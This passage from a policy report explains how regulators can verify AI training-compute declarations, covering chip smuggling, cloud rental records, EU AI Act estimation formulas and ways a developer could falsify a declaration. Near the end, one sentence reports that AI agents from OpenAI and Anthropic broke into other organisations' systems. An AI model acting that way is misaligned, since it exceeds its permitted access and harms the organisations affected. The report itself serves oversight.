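Unrecorded purchases are more serious because they make the limit too low. If the hypothetical developer secretly bought 5,000 chips from a reseller, its true capacity would be a quarter higher than its account showed.

The best evidence on how chips disappear comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has made smuggling profitable. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have traced some of the missing chips.

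One of the largest suspected cases came to light through a mismatch between the chips a company had imported and those found at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites in *Diversion and resale* (2026). NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, leaving 50,000 unexplained. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, says that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but neither this nor the shortfall proves that the chips went there.

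In another case, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through an intermediary company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use what it was ordering. This suggests an inexpensive check in which officials compare a buyer's orders with its available floor space and electricity.

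The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the true total at about 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, a third of China's, and 33 times the size of the invented fleet.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It adjusted the known cases for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and it separately multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The detection rate is the least certain input. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly because tax evasion is detected at about that rate. It also considers rates from 10% to 80%, and the lowest implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest.

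CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, had an earlier central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, similar to Epoch AI's 169,000. It also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a combined stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers' claims were true. The two estimates support each other less than fully independent ones would, because Epoch AI took much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS.

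The risk varies by type of owner. Epoch AI assumes that the largest American cloud companies didn't pass on their chips to China, and most of the known diversion went through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. A delivery note for Microsoft is therefore much better evidence of where the chips are now than one for a two-year-old company with no known customers.

### From a fleet to its largest training run

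Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would not show how much of its computation went into its largest model. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. Epoch AI reports that research used more of OpenAI's computation than inference that year, but that the two were roughly equal in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they made up about 5% of the company's total computation in 2025.

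Applying this percentage to other developers would be a mistake. At 40% utilisation, the invented fleet can perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. 5% of that is 1.2 × 10^25, but the declared run was four times as large. A company with few customers and one big model can easily use a much larger share of its compute on that model than OpenAI did.

A developer can also change its share at will, for example by pausing its experiments for three months and using every chip for a single training run. Anyone estimating an upper limit on training compute therefore has to assume that all the chips were used to train one model.

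### Caps and licences

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, capped chip imports for a large group of countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

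Total processing performance is a chip's speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The multiplication corrects for differences in number format, so an H100 scores about 15,800 whether the official uses its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). The hypothetical developer's fleet would have used up 40% of a country's allowance.

The cap left room for very large training runs, since 50,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Chips below a certain performance didn't count towards the cap, including the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. China wasn't under the cap, but its purchases show how much computing power such an exemption can let through. It imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s in little more than a year, which is over four times the cap.

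Sales to China depend on licences, and the policy has changed repeatedly. The United States began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed the requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. NVIDIA later obtained American licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. Among other conditions, the Commerce Department requires that these exports not reduce the supply for American customers. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had shipped none of these chips to China by the end of January 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Huang said in March that the company was starting up production for Chinese customers.

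The H200 case shows that a licence sets only a maximum for deliveries. An official who recorded licensed chips as deliveries in the stock account would have counted chips that were not yet in China and might never arrive.

### Checking where chips are after the sale

Caps and licences apply when chips are exported, but most diversion happens later. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of NVIDIA chips. Fortune (2025) reported that he had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

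The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would automate part of this work by requiring export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. Older chips may also lack the necessary security features, which Shavit acknowledges is a problem for his own monitoring plan.

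Regular location checks would have revealed the Megaspeed discrepancy much earlier. Chips that had left the company's sites would have responded from a different location or stopped responding, and the official could have asked about them within weeks. However, the checks wouldn't show who was using a chip, because a customer in another country can rent one over the internet without moving it.

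## Counting from cloud rental records

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with 50,000 unexplained chips, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An official needs Megaspeed's rental records to identify the developers who use its chips.

Developers mostly rent chips for ordinary business reasons. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is expensive to build, and larger data centres are cheaper to run per chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers therefore often rent. A developer that needs 16,000 chips for three months can rent them for that period and leave the provider to find a customer for the other nine months of the year.

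Export controls added another reason to count rentals. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent them in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of AI chips.

### What a provider already records

Cloud providers keep records to bill customers, manage their machines and show that they delivered the promised service. The table lists the records that matter most for counting compute.

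| Record | What an official can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Customer | Who pays, though this may be a subsidiary or a reseller |
| Type and number of chips | The peak speed of the rented cluster |
| Start and end of the rental | The number of chip-hours |
| Network between the chips | Whether they could work together on one large model |
| Power consumption | Roughly how busy the chips were |
| Data traffic between machines | Clues to the type of work |

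None of this requires the provider to read the customer's code or data. But Heim and colleagues say that without that access, a provider can't currently verify what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

Rental chains create a risk of double counting. If a data-centre owner rents 5,000 chips to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer, the owner and the cloud company will each have a record of renting out the same 5,000 chips. An official who adds the two records gets 10,000. The official should count only the rental to the last customer in the chain, which decides what the chips do.

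### Recognising a training run

Erben and colleagues, drawing on Heim and colleagues, describe two steps for checking a developer's declaration against its provider's records. The official first establishes what type of work the customer did, then how large it was.

The simplest clue to the type of workload is the hardware. Renting tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for long enough is evidence of a large training run. A customer with the same number of chips spread across many sites with slow connections is less likely to be training a large model. But a company serving a popular model also needs many chips.

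Network traffic can help to distinguish training from answering questions. In a typical training run, the chips work on different parts of the data and repeatedly exchange large volumes of corrections to the model's parameters. A group of chips that answers questions mainly sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. A cloud provider could write rules to recognise these patterns, or train a classifier on workloads whose type it already knows.

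These methods should work better on customers who aren't trying to hide anything. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to classify workloads from outside measures such as power consumption if a state is trying to disguise them. They think temporary access to the code would help by supplying correctly labelled examples. Some newer training methods make even honest customers' workloads harder to classify, because the model generates large amounts of text and then learns from it, so much of the training run resembles inference.

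### Bounding its size

For the second step, the official applies the formula for owned chips to the rental period. Take an invented tenant that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours:

5,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.18 million seconds × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost exactly the European threshold. If the tenant used all the chips for one model, it would cross the threshold at just over 39% utilisation and stay below it at 38%, with the same bill in both cases.

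The tenant's largest training run may also be much smaller than the total. Suppose the tenant trained a model for 40 days and used the chips for the other 20 to serve customers with an older model. At 40% utilisation, the training run took 6.8 × 10^24 operations.

Erben and colleagues therefore call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only if the real utilisation was no higher than the assumed one. If the tenant had managed 50%, it could have performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the estimate. A safe limit has to assume 100% utilisation, which gives 2.6 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers and 5.1 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The official can then be sure that the tenant didn't reach 10^26 operations on these chips, but not that it stayed below 10^25.

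Providers can narrow the range with records of activity, such as traffic within and between chips. Erben and colleagues expect this to be more precise than assuming a utilisation rate, but still regard the result as an upper bound unless the official combines several kinds of measurement.

### Identifying the customer

A cloud bill may name a subsidiary, a reseller or a little-known company. Banks have the same problem with money laundering, and the law requires them to identify their customers. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar "know your customer" scheme for American cloud providers. Under such schemes, as Erben and colleagues describe them, providers would identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute, and could also record their corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the chips.

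The proposal has not been adopted, but Executive Order 14110 contained a basic version for foreign customers. American cloud providers were to identify foreigners who used their chips to train highly capable models and report the training to the Commerce Department. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, whose models can pose the same risks.

The department published a draft rule on foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), which suggests that providers did not already have a general duty to report.

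The Remote Access Security Act concerns export controls rather than training compute. It would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over a network. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill leaves BIS to decide the countries, chips and licence requirements. BIS could therefore require customer checks under the bill, but the bill itself does not require any.

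The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The bill lapses if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

BIS has issued a rule without waiting for the new law. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A Chinese tenant with 5,000 H100s would have more than six times that amount.

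The rule makes chip exporters ask data centres about their customers. BIS expects an exporter to keep records of the data centre's checks on those customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this warning sign before selling, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through intermediaries, so records that name only a reseller aren't enough.

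The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

The new limit, like the cluster trigger in Executive Order 14110, applies to computing speed rather than total operations. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the European threshold, and twice as many in two years. The rule can produce good evidence of who rents chips, but a regulator with a training threshold would still have to work out what the renters did with the chips.

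### Runs split between providers

Suppose the invented developer had rented its 16,000 chips instead of owning them, with 3,200 from each of five providers. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, each provider's chips would perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations. No provider would see a workload above the European threshold, although the whole run would be nearly five times the threshold.

Slow connections make it harder to train at five sites at once, but Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. The developer could also use the providers in turn, training on 16,000 chips at the first for 18 days, then copying the model to the second and continuing there. This requires no fast connection between the sites, and each provider would again see 9.8 × 10^24 operations.

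The remedy is for the regulator to add up each customer's records across providers, with a reporting limit well below the legal threshold. If providers reported every customer that might have used more than 10^24 operations, the developer would have to split its run among about 50 providers to avoid being reported. The regulator would also need to know who ultimately owns each customer, or the developer could rent through five subsidiaries whose records would not be added together. The November rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work as a single system, but a company that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers would apparently stay below the limit.

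### Developers that own their cloud

The invented developer owns its chips, so no outside provider has a record of its run. Several real developers are in a similar position, including Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming to have no customers. This would produce detailed records, but the developer would be writing both the declaration and the evidence for it. Erben and colleagues concede that providers' data may be less valuable in such cases. The same doubt arises, to a lesser degree, when the provider is a close partner of the developer. For these companies, the regulator has to rely more on the account of chip ownership and on measurements at the data centre.

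### Confidential records and foreign data centres

Rental records can show a company's competitors when it is training a large model and how much it spends. The cloud provider already has this information, so the new risk comes mainly from passing it on. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should in many cases keep the records and release them only when the law requires it, for example under a warrant. Regulators might require automatic reports only for very large training runs, which would affect few companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's also protect personal data much more strictly than company data. These points seem to answer the concern for basic billing data, but less well for detailed activity logs, from which a competitor might learn something about a developer's methods.

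Jurisdiction is a more serious obstacle for Europe. Erben and colleagues report that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European officials would need to enforce their law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the United States. The figure counts data centres rather than chips, so it doesn't show how much AI computing power is outside their jurisdiction.

US export rules apply to American chips even in data centres abroad, so the United States can require those data centres to check their customers as a condition of getting the chips. Europe lacks this power. Its strongest influence comes from its market, since developers must comply with the AI Act to sell their models there. It is therefore easier for European officials to question a developer than to question its cloud provider.

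### Records supplied at the developer's request

Because of these obstacles, Erben and colleagues suggest considering a voluntary approach, in which the regulator would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance. The providers would be free to refuse. A developer that requests its own records has consented to their release, which removes much of the confidentiality problem. The regulator also doesn't have to compel a foreign company to cooperate.

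An upper bound is especially useful to a developer that wants to show it stayed below a threshold. If it rented only 900 H100s for 60 days, it can't have exceeded 9.3 × 10^24 operations, even if every chip ran at its 8-bit peak the whole time. It could prove this with a bill, without disclosing its utilisation or anything about its model. The tenant with 5,000 chips would need more than a bill, such as activity logs for the 20 days it spent serving customers.

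A provider's bill does not cover chips rented elsewhere, and the developer chooses which providers to ask. The regulator could compare the bills with the total cloud spending in the developer's audited accounts, and have providers send the records directly so that nobody can edit them on the way. A developer hiding an entire run would not ask for the records, so the voluntary approach is much better for checking declared runs than for finding undeclared ones. A refusal would still stand out if most other developers took part.

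## Estimating the compute of a declared training run

Purchase and rental records can give an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, but a developer's declaration gives a specific number. The developer knows which chips the run used, for how long, and how large the model is. To check the number, an official needs to understand how the developer calculated it and which steps could contain an error or a lie.

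The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. Developers can use either, or any other method they consider accurate enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The July 2025 version was still on the Commission's website in late August 2026.

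### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

The training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the average utilisation. The invented developer's 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP came from this formula, with 16,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. At the same utilisation, 8,000 chips for 30 days followed by 16,000 chips for 75 days give the same total as 16,000 chips for 90 days. If the run mixes types of chip, the developer uses the chips' average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

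Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to check, because it comes from the developer's own measurements. Monitoring software may also report utilisation as the share of time that a chip is busy, rather than the share of its peak operations that it performs. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing only 40% of its peak operations, and a developer that put 95% into the formula would more than double its estimate.

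### The architecture method

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a large, dense language model, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The invented model has 400 billion parameters and about 20.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 × 10^9 × 20.5 × 10^12 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results match because the case is invented. Real estimates rarely agree so well.

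The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token by multiplying each parameter by a number derived from the text and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to reduce the error. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. The first traces the error back to earlier parts of the model, and the second determines how to change each parameter. Together they add four operations, for a total of six. If a developer freezes some parameters so that they don't change, the software can skip the second calculation for them, and Erben and colleagues count only four operations for each.

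D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the data set instead would make the compute estimate 164 times too low.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If the invented model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the European threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure ten times too high.

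The European Commission gives the short formula only for some dense models. For other designs, developers can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This count excludes inactive experts.

The short formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer. The guidelines advise developers to check that this compute is negligible by comparing the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This is probably a drafting error, because almost any model would pass. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with inputs of several billion tokens.

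### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes attention, which gives 4.06 × 10^25. The short formula's result is only about 6% lower, even though Meta used texts of 131,000 tokens for around 5% of the training. Most of the other texts had about 8,000 tokens.

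An official can also rearrange the hardware formula to estimate how long the training should have taken. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 68 days, or 27 million chip-hours, to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The higher figure of 4.06 × 10^25 would take about 72 days. Across Erben and colleagues' typical range for utilisation, the lower figure could take from 45 days at 60% to 136 days at 20%.

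This calculation can expose an implausible declaration. If a developer claimed to have trained the same model on the same chips in 30 days, the run would have needed about 90% utilisation, far above the typical range. A claim of 60 days would be plausible, so the official couldn't reject it without better evidence.

Breakdowns probably don't explain large differences between the methods. Chips failed about every three hours during the Llama training, but these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

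### Number formats

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, however many bits each number has. Training the invented model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would therefore still take 4.9 × 10^25 operations. The chips could finish in about 45 days at the same utilisation, because their peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers.

The number format still matters in the hardware method because the developer has to enter the peak speed for that format. If it trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the 16-bit peak, it would report only half the operations. Many runs mix formats, and Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format when the developer can't separate the operations by format. This may overstate the compute, but it prevents a developer from using the mixture to underreport it.

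The argument for counting 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally is that precision makes little difference to capability. With the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

Erben and colleagues are less consistent about models whose parameters take only one bit each. They suggest that the factor in the short formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16, because such models replace most multiplications with additions. That would reduce the invented run to 1.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the European threshold. But they derive 0.16 from the energy that the arithmetic saves, not from the number of operations, so it doesn't fit the Commission's rule.

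### The margin of error

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes the true value is within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, its assumptions and the estimate's uncertainty. A declaration of 4.9 × 10^25 therefore allows a true value between about 3.4 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25, all well above the European threshold.

The margin matters more near the threshold of 10^25, where an honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong to a run on either side. Few models should fall into this range, because it is narrow compared with the differences in compute between models. But a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can aim for the bottom of the range and choose the more favourable assumption wherever it has a choice.

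### When a developer has to notify

The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model has reached the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or the developer knows that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

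Suppose the invented developer settles its plan on 1 March and starts training on 10 March. It has to notify the Commission by 15 March. The run passes 10^25 operations on its 19th day, so a developer that waited until then to notify would miss the deadline.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute use during training and after the model's release. For example, it might extend the run because the model is still improving, or fine-tune the model later. Separate rules apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model.

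The architecture method is usually safer to use before a run starts. If the plan fixes the model and the number of training tokens, slower chips make the run longer but don't change the number of operations. With the hardware method, a developer has to predict utilisation and duration, and an error in either changes the estimate.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 4.9 × 10^25, and describe how the developer reached it. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and duration, and the model's basic design. They also proposed a more detailed report after training, when the developer has measurements instead of forecasts. An official could then compare the plan with the result.

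A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. If the developer doesn't notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates, which the Commission's guidelines do not require. An official could then compare the two without visiting the data centre.

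In 23 cases where both estimates were available, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An honest developer's two estimates can therefore easily differ by a factor of two. One reason is that chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips do a third more work than the short formula predicts.

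They suggest treating a more than tenfold difference between the estimates as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. An official should probably start asking questions at a much smaller difference. If both estimates are within the 30% margin, the higher can be at most about 1.9 times the lower. A larger difference means at least one is outside the margin, though this may be an honest mistake.

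One figure in the European Commission's own examples is questionable. The developer of a language model with a billion parameters reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, from which the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming 50% utilisation. For the short formula to give the same result, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest number the Commission gives for any other language model in its examples. The hardware estimate alone does not reveal this problem. The real utilisation may have been much lower than 50%, or the chip-hours may have included other work.

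Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product, as the single official figure. For estimates of 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, it is about 1.2 × 10^25. An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives almost the same result for these estimates.

Averaging works well for honest errors, but it lets a developer lower the result by understating one estimate. Suppose the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer claims 8.0 × 10^24 by the architecture method. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, which looks normal, but their geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A regulator that suspects dishonesty should use the higher estimate until the developer explains the difference.

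The comparison also means little if the developer calculates utilisation from the model's parameter count and the tokens processed per second, as developers often do. The invented model processes about 2.64 million tokens per second. Multiplying that by 6 and by 400 billion parameters gives 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 40% of the chips' combined peak. If the developer puts this 40% into the hardware formula, the result is the architecture estimate again, whether or not the token count is correct. The official therefore needs to ask how the developer measured utilisation. A figure from counters in the chips would be much more independent, though the developer still has to report it honestly.

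The two methods also rely on different information. Developers often regard the size of the model and its training data as confidential, while the number of chips is less sensitive and easier for others to confirm. This is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if a regulator uses only one. Its main disadvantage is that it can't distinguish between different kinds of work done on the same chips.

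### A false declaration that adds up

A dishonest developer can make both estimates agree by claiming fewer tokens and a shorter duration. The table shows how the invented developer could hide its run this way. The electricity figures assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| | True run | False declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20.5 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
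| Duration on 16,000 chips | 90 days | 17.5 days |
| Architecture estimate | 4.9 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Hardware estimate | 4.9 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Electricity | 48 gigawatt-hours | 9.4 gigawatt-hours |

Every figure in the false declaration is plausible, and comparing the two estimates does not show that it is false. The claimed total is below 10^25, so the developer has no duty to notify the Commission. The false figures would appear only in the model's technical documentation, which the Commission may never request. Some developers that release their models under an open-source licence don't have to prepare this documentation, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

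Officials need evidence that doesn't come from the developer. If the developer had rented its chips, the cloud provider's records would show whether it used them for 17.5 days or for 90. Outsiders can count the parameters of a model that anyone can download, but not the tokens it was trained on. Officials can also check the declaration in a few other ways from outside the data centre.

The technical documentation has to include the known or estimated energy used for training. An official can divide this figure by each chip's power draw to get the chip-hours, then apply the hardware formula. The developer can falsify this figure too, so the electricity company's bill is better evidence. In the invented case, the bill would show about 39 gigawatt-hours more than the declared run needed. But the developer could say that its chips spent the other 72.5 days serving customers, and a monthly total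 for the whole building wouldn't disprove it. Energy data is therefore most useful when a site does little besides training or when the official can get readings for separate parts of the site.

Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest estimating a model's likely training compute from its benchmark results. If a model with a declared 9.6 × 10^24 operations performed like others that took 5 × 10^25, the official would have a reason to ask why.

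A developer whose model performs better than its declared compute predicts may have found a better method. In one experiment, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using additional training that took only about 2% of the original compute. Combining many tests makes the comparison more reliable, because compute predicts average performance better than performance on any one task. A developer can also train a model to do worse on well-known tests, so an ordinary result doesn't confirm the declaration. Officials can run the tests only after the model exists, often when it is already on sale.

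**Whistleblowers.** An employee who worked on the run may know that it lasted 90 days, even if the declared figures are consistent with each other. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The Commission has launched a tool for confidential reports, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Whistleblowers are probably the best hope of exposing a consistent lie about chips that the developer owns. But an official can't order such a report, and a company can limit how many employees see the full figures, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that a declaration is true.

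If the official combines these checks, a dishonest developer has to keep more evidence consistent with its story. It would have to explain the extra electricity, account for the model's performance and trust everyone who knew the real dates not to reveal them. None of the checks can prove that an honest declaration is accurate, and they are better at detecting a declaration that is wrong by a factor of five than one that is wrong by 30%.

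### What the Commission has asked for so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

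According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the first set, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

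In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that these replies concern safety and security rather than copyright. None of these accounts mentions a request for training compute figures.

The Commission could make such a request under the same powers, which let it demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It could ask for the inputs to both formulas and records of how the developer measured utilisation. A developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so lying in reply to a formal request is riskier than leaving a false figure in a file.

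*EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, because it doesn't want to depend only on what developers tell it. It could compare benchmark results from these tests with declared compute.

Developers submit their notifications through a secure online system. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain the procedure but don't give the number of notifications received. Developers that put their models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not yet have compute figures for many older models.

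## Deciding which computation counts towards a model

Both formulas for a declared run require the developer to know which operations belong to the model. These are obvious for a simple pre-training run, but less so when other models generated part of the training data or graded the new model's answers, or when the developer built the model from older ones. In those cases, two people can agree on everything the chips did and still arrive at different totals because they count different operations.

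AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, shows how much a total can depend on whether search is counted. The program learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and the training software then adjusted its parameters to predict the moves the search had found. Erben and colleagues put the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training on that move at about 10^11. The search took about 540 times as much computation as the training, so a rule that counted only the training would miss more than 99.8% of the total.

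The same question arises, usually on a smaller scale, for language models that learn from their own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem, which corresponds to AlphaGo Zero's search, and the training software then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

### The European Commission's list

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 applies to "cumulative" training compute. An explanatory recital at the start of the law says that this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

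| Computation | Counts? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Always |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer throws away |
| Training older models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes | Covers merging, averaging and using old parameters as a starting point |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may look the same as other public data |
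| Evaluations and safety tests | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only people learn from them |
| Training a teacher model | No | None given |
| Training a reward model | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

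This list applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the general-purpose threshold of 10^23, the guidelines count only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, so the same model can have two correct totals, one for each threshold.

Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. But it doesn't have to count a failed experiment in generating synthetic data if it discards the results. The distinction depends heavily on how the developer describes its work. If it generates ten batches and uses one, it could call the other nine rejected samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't. An official would have to ask whether the developer compared the batches to choose the best, or gave up on one method before trying another.

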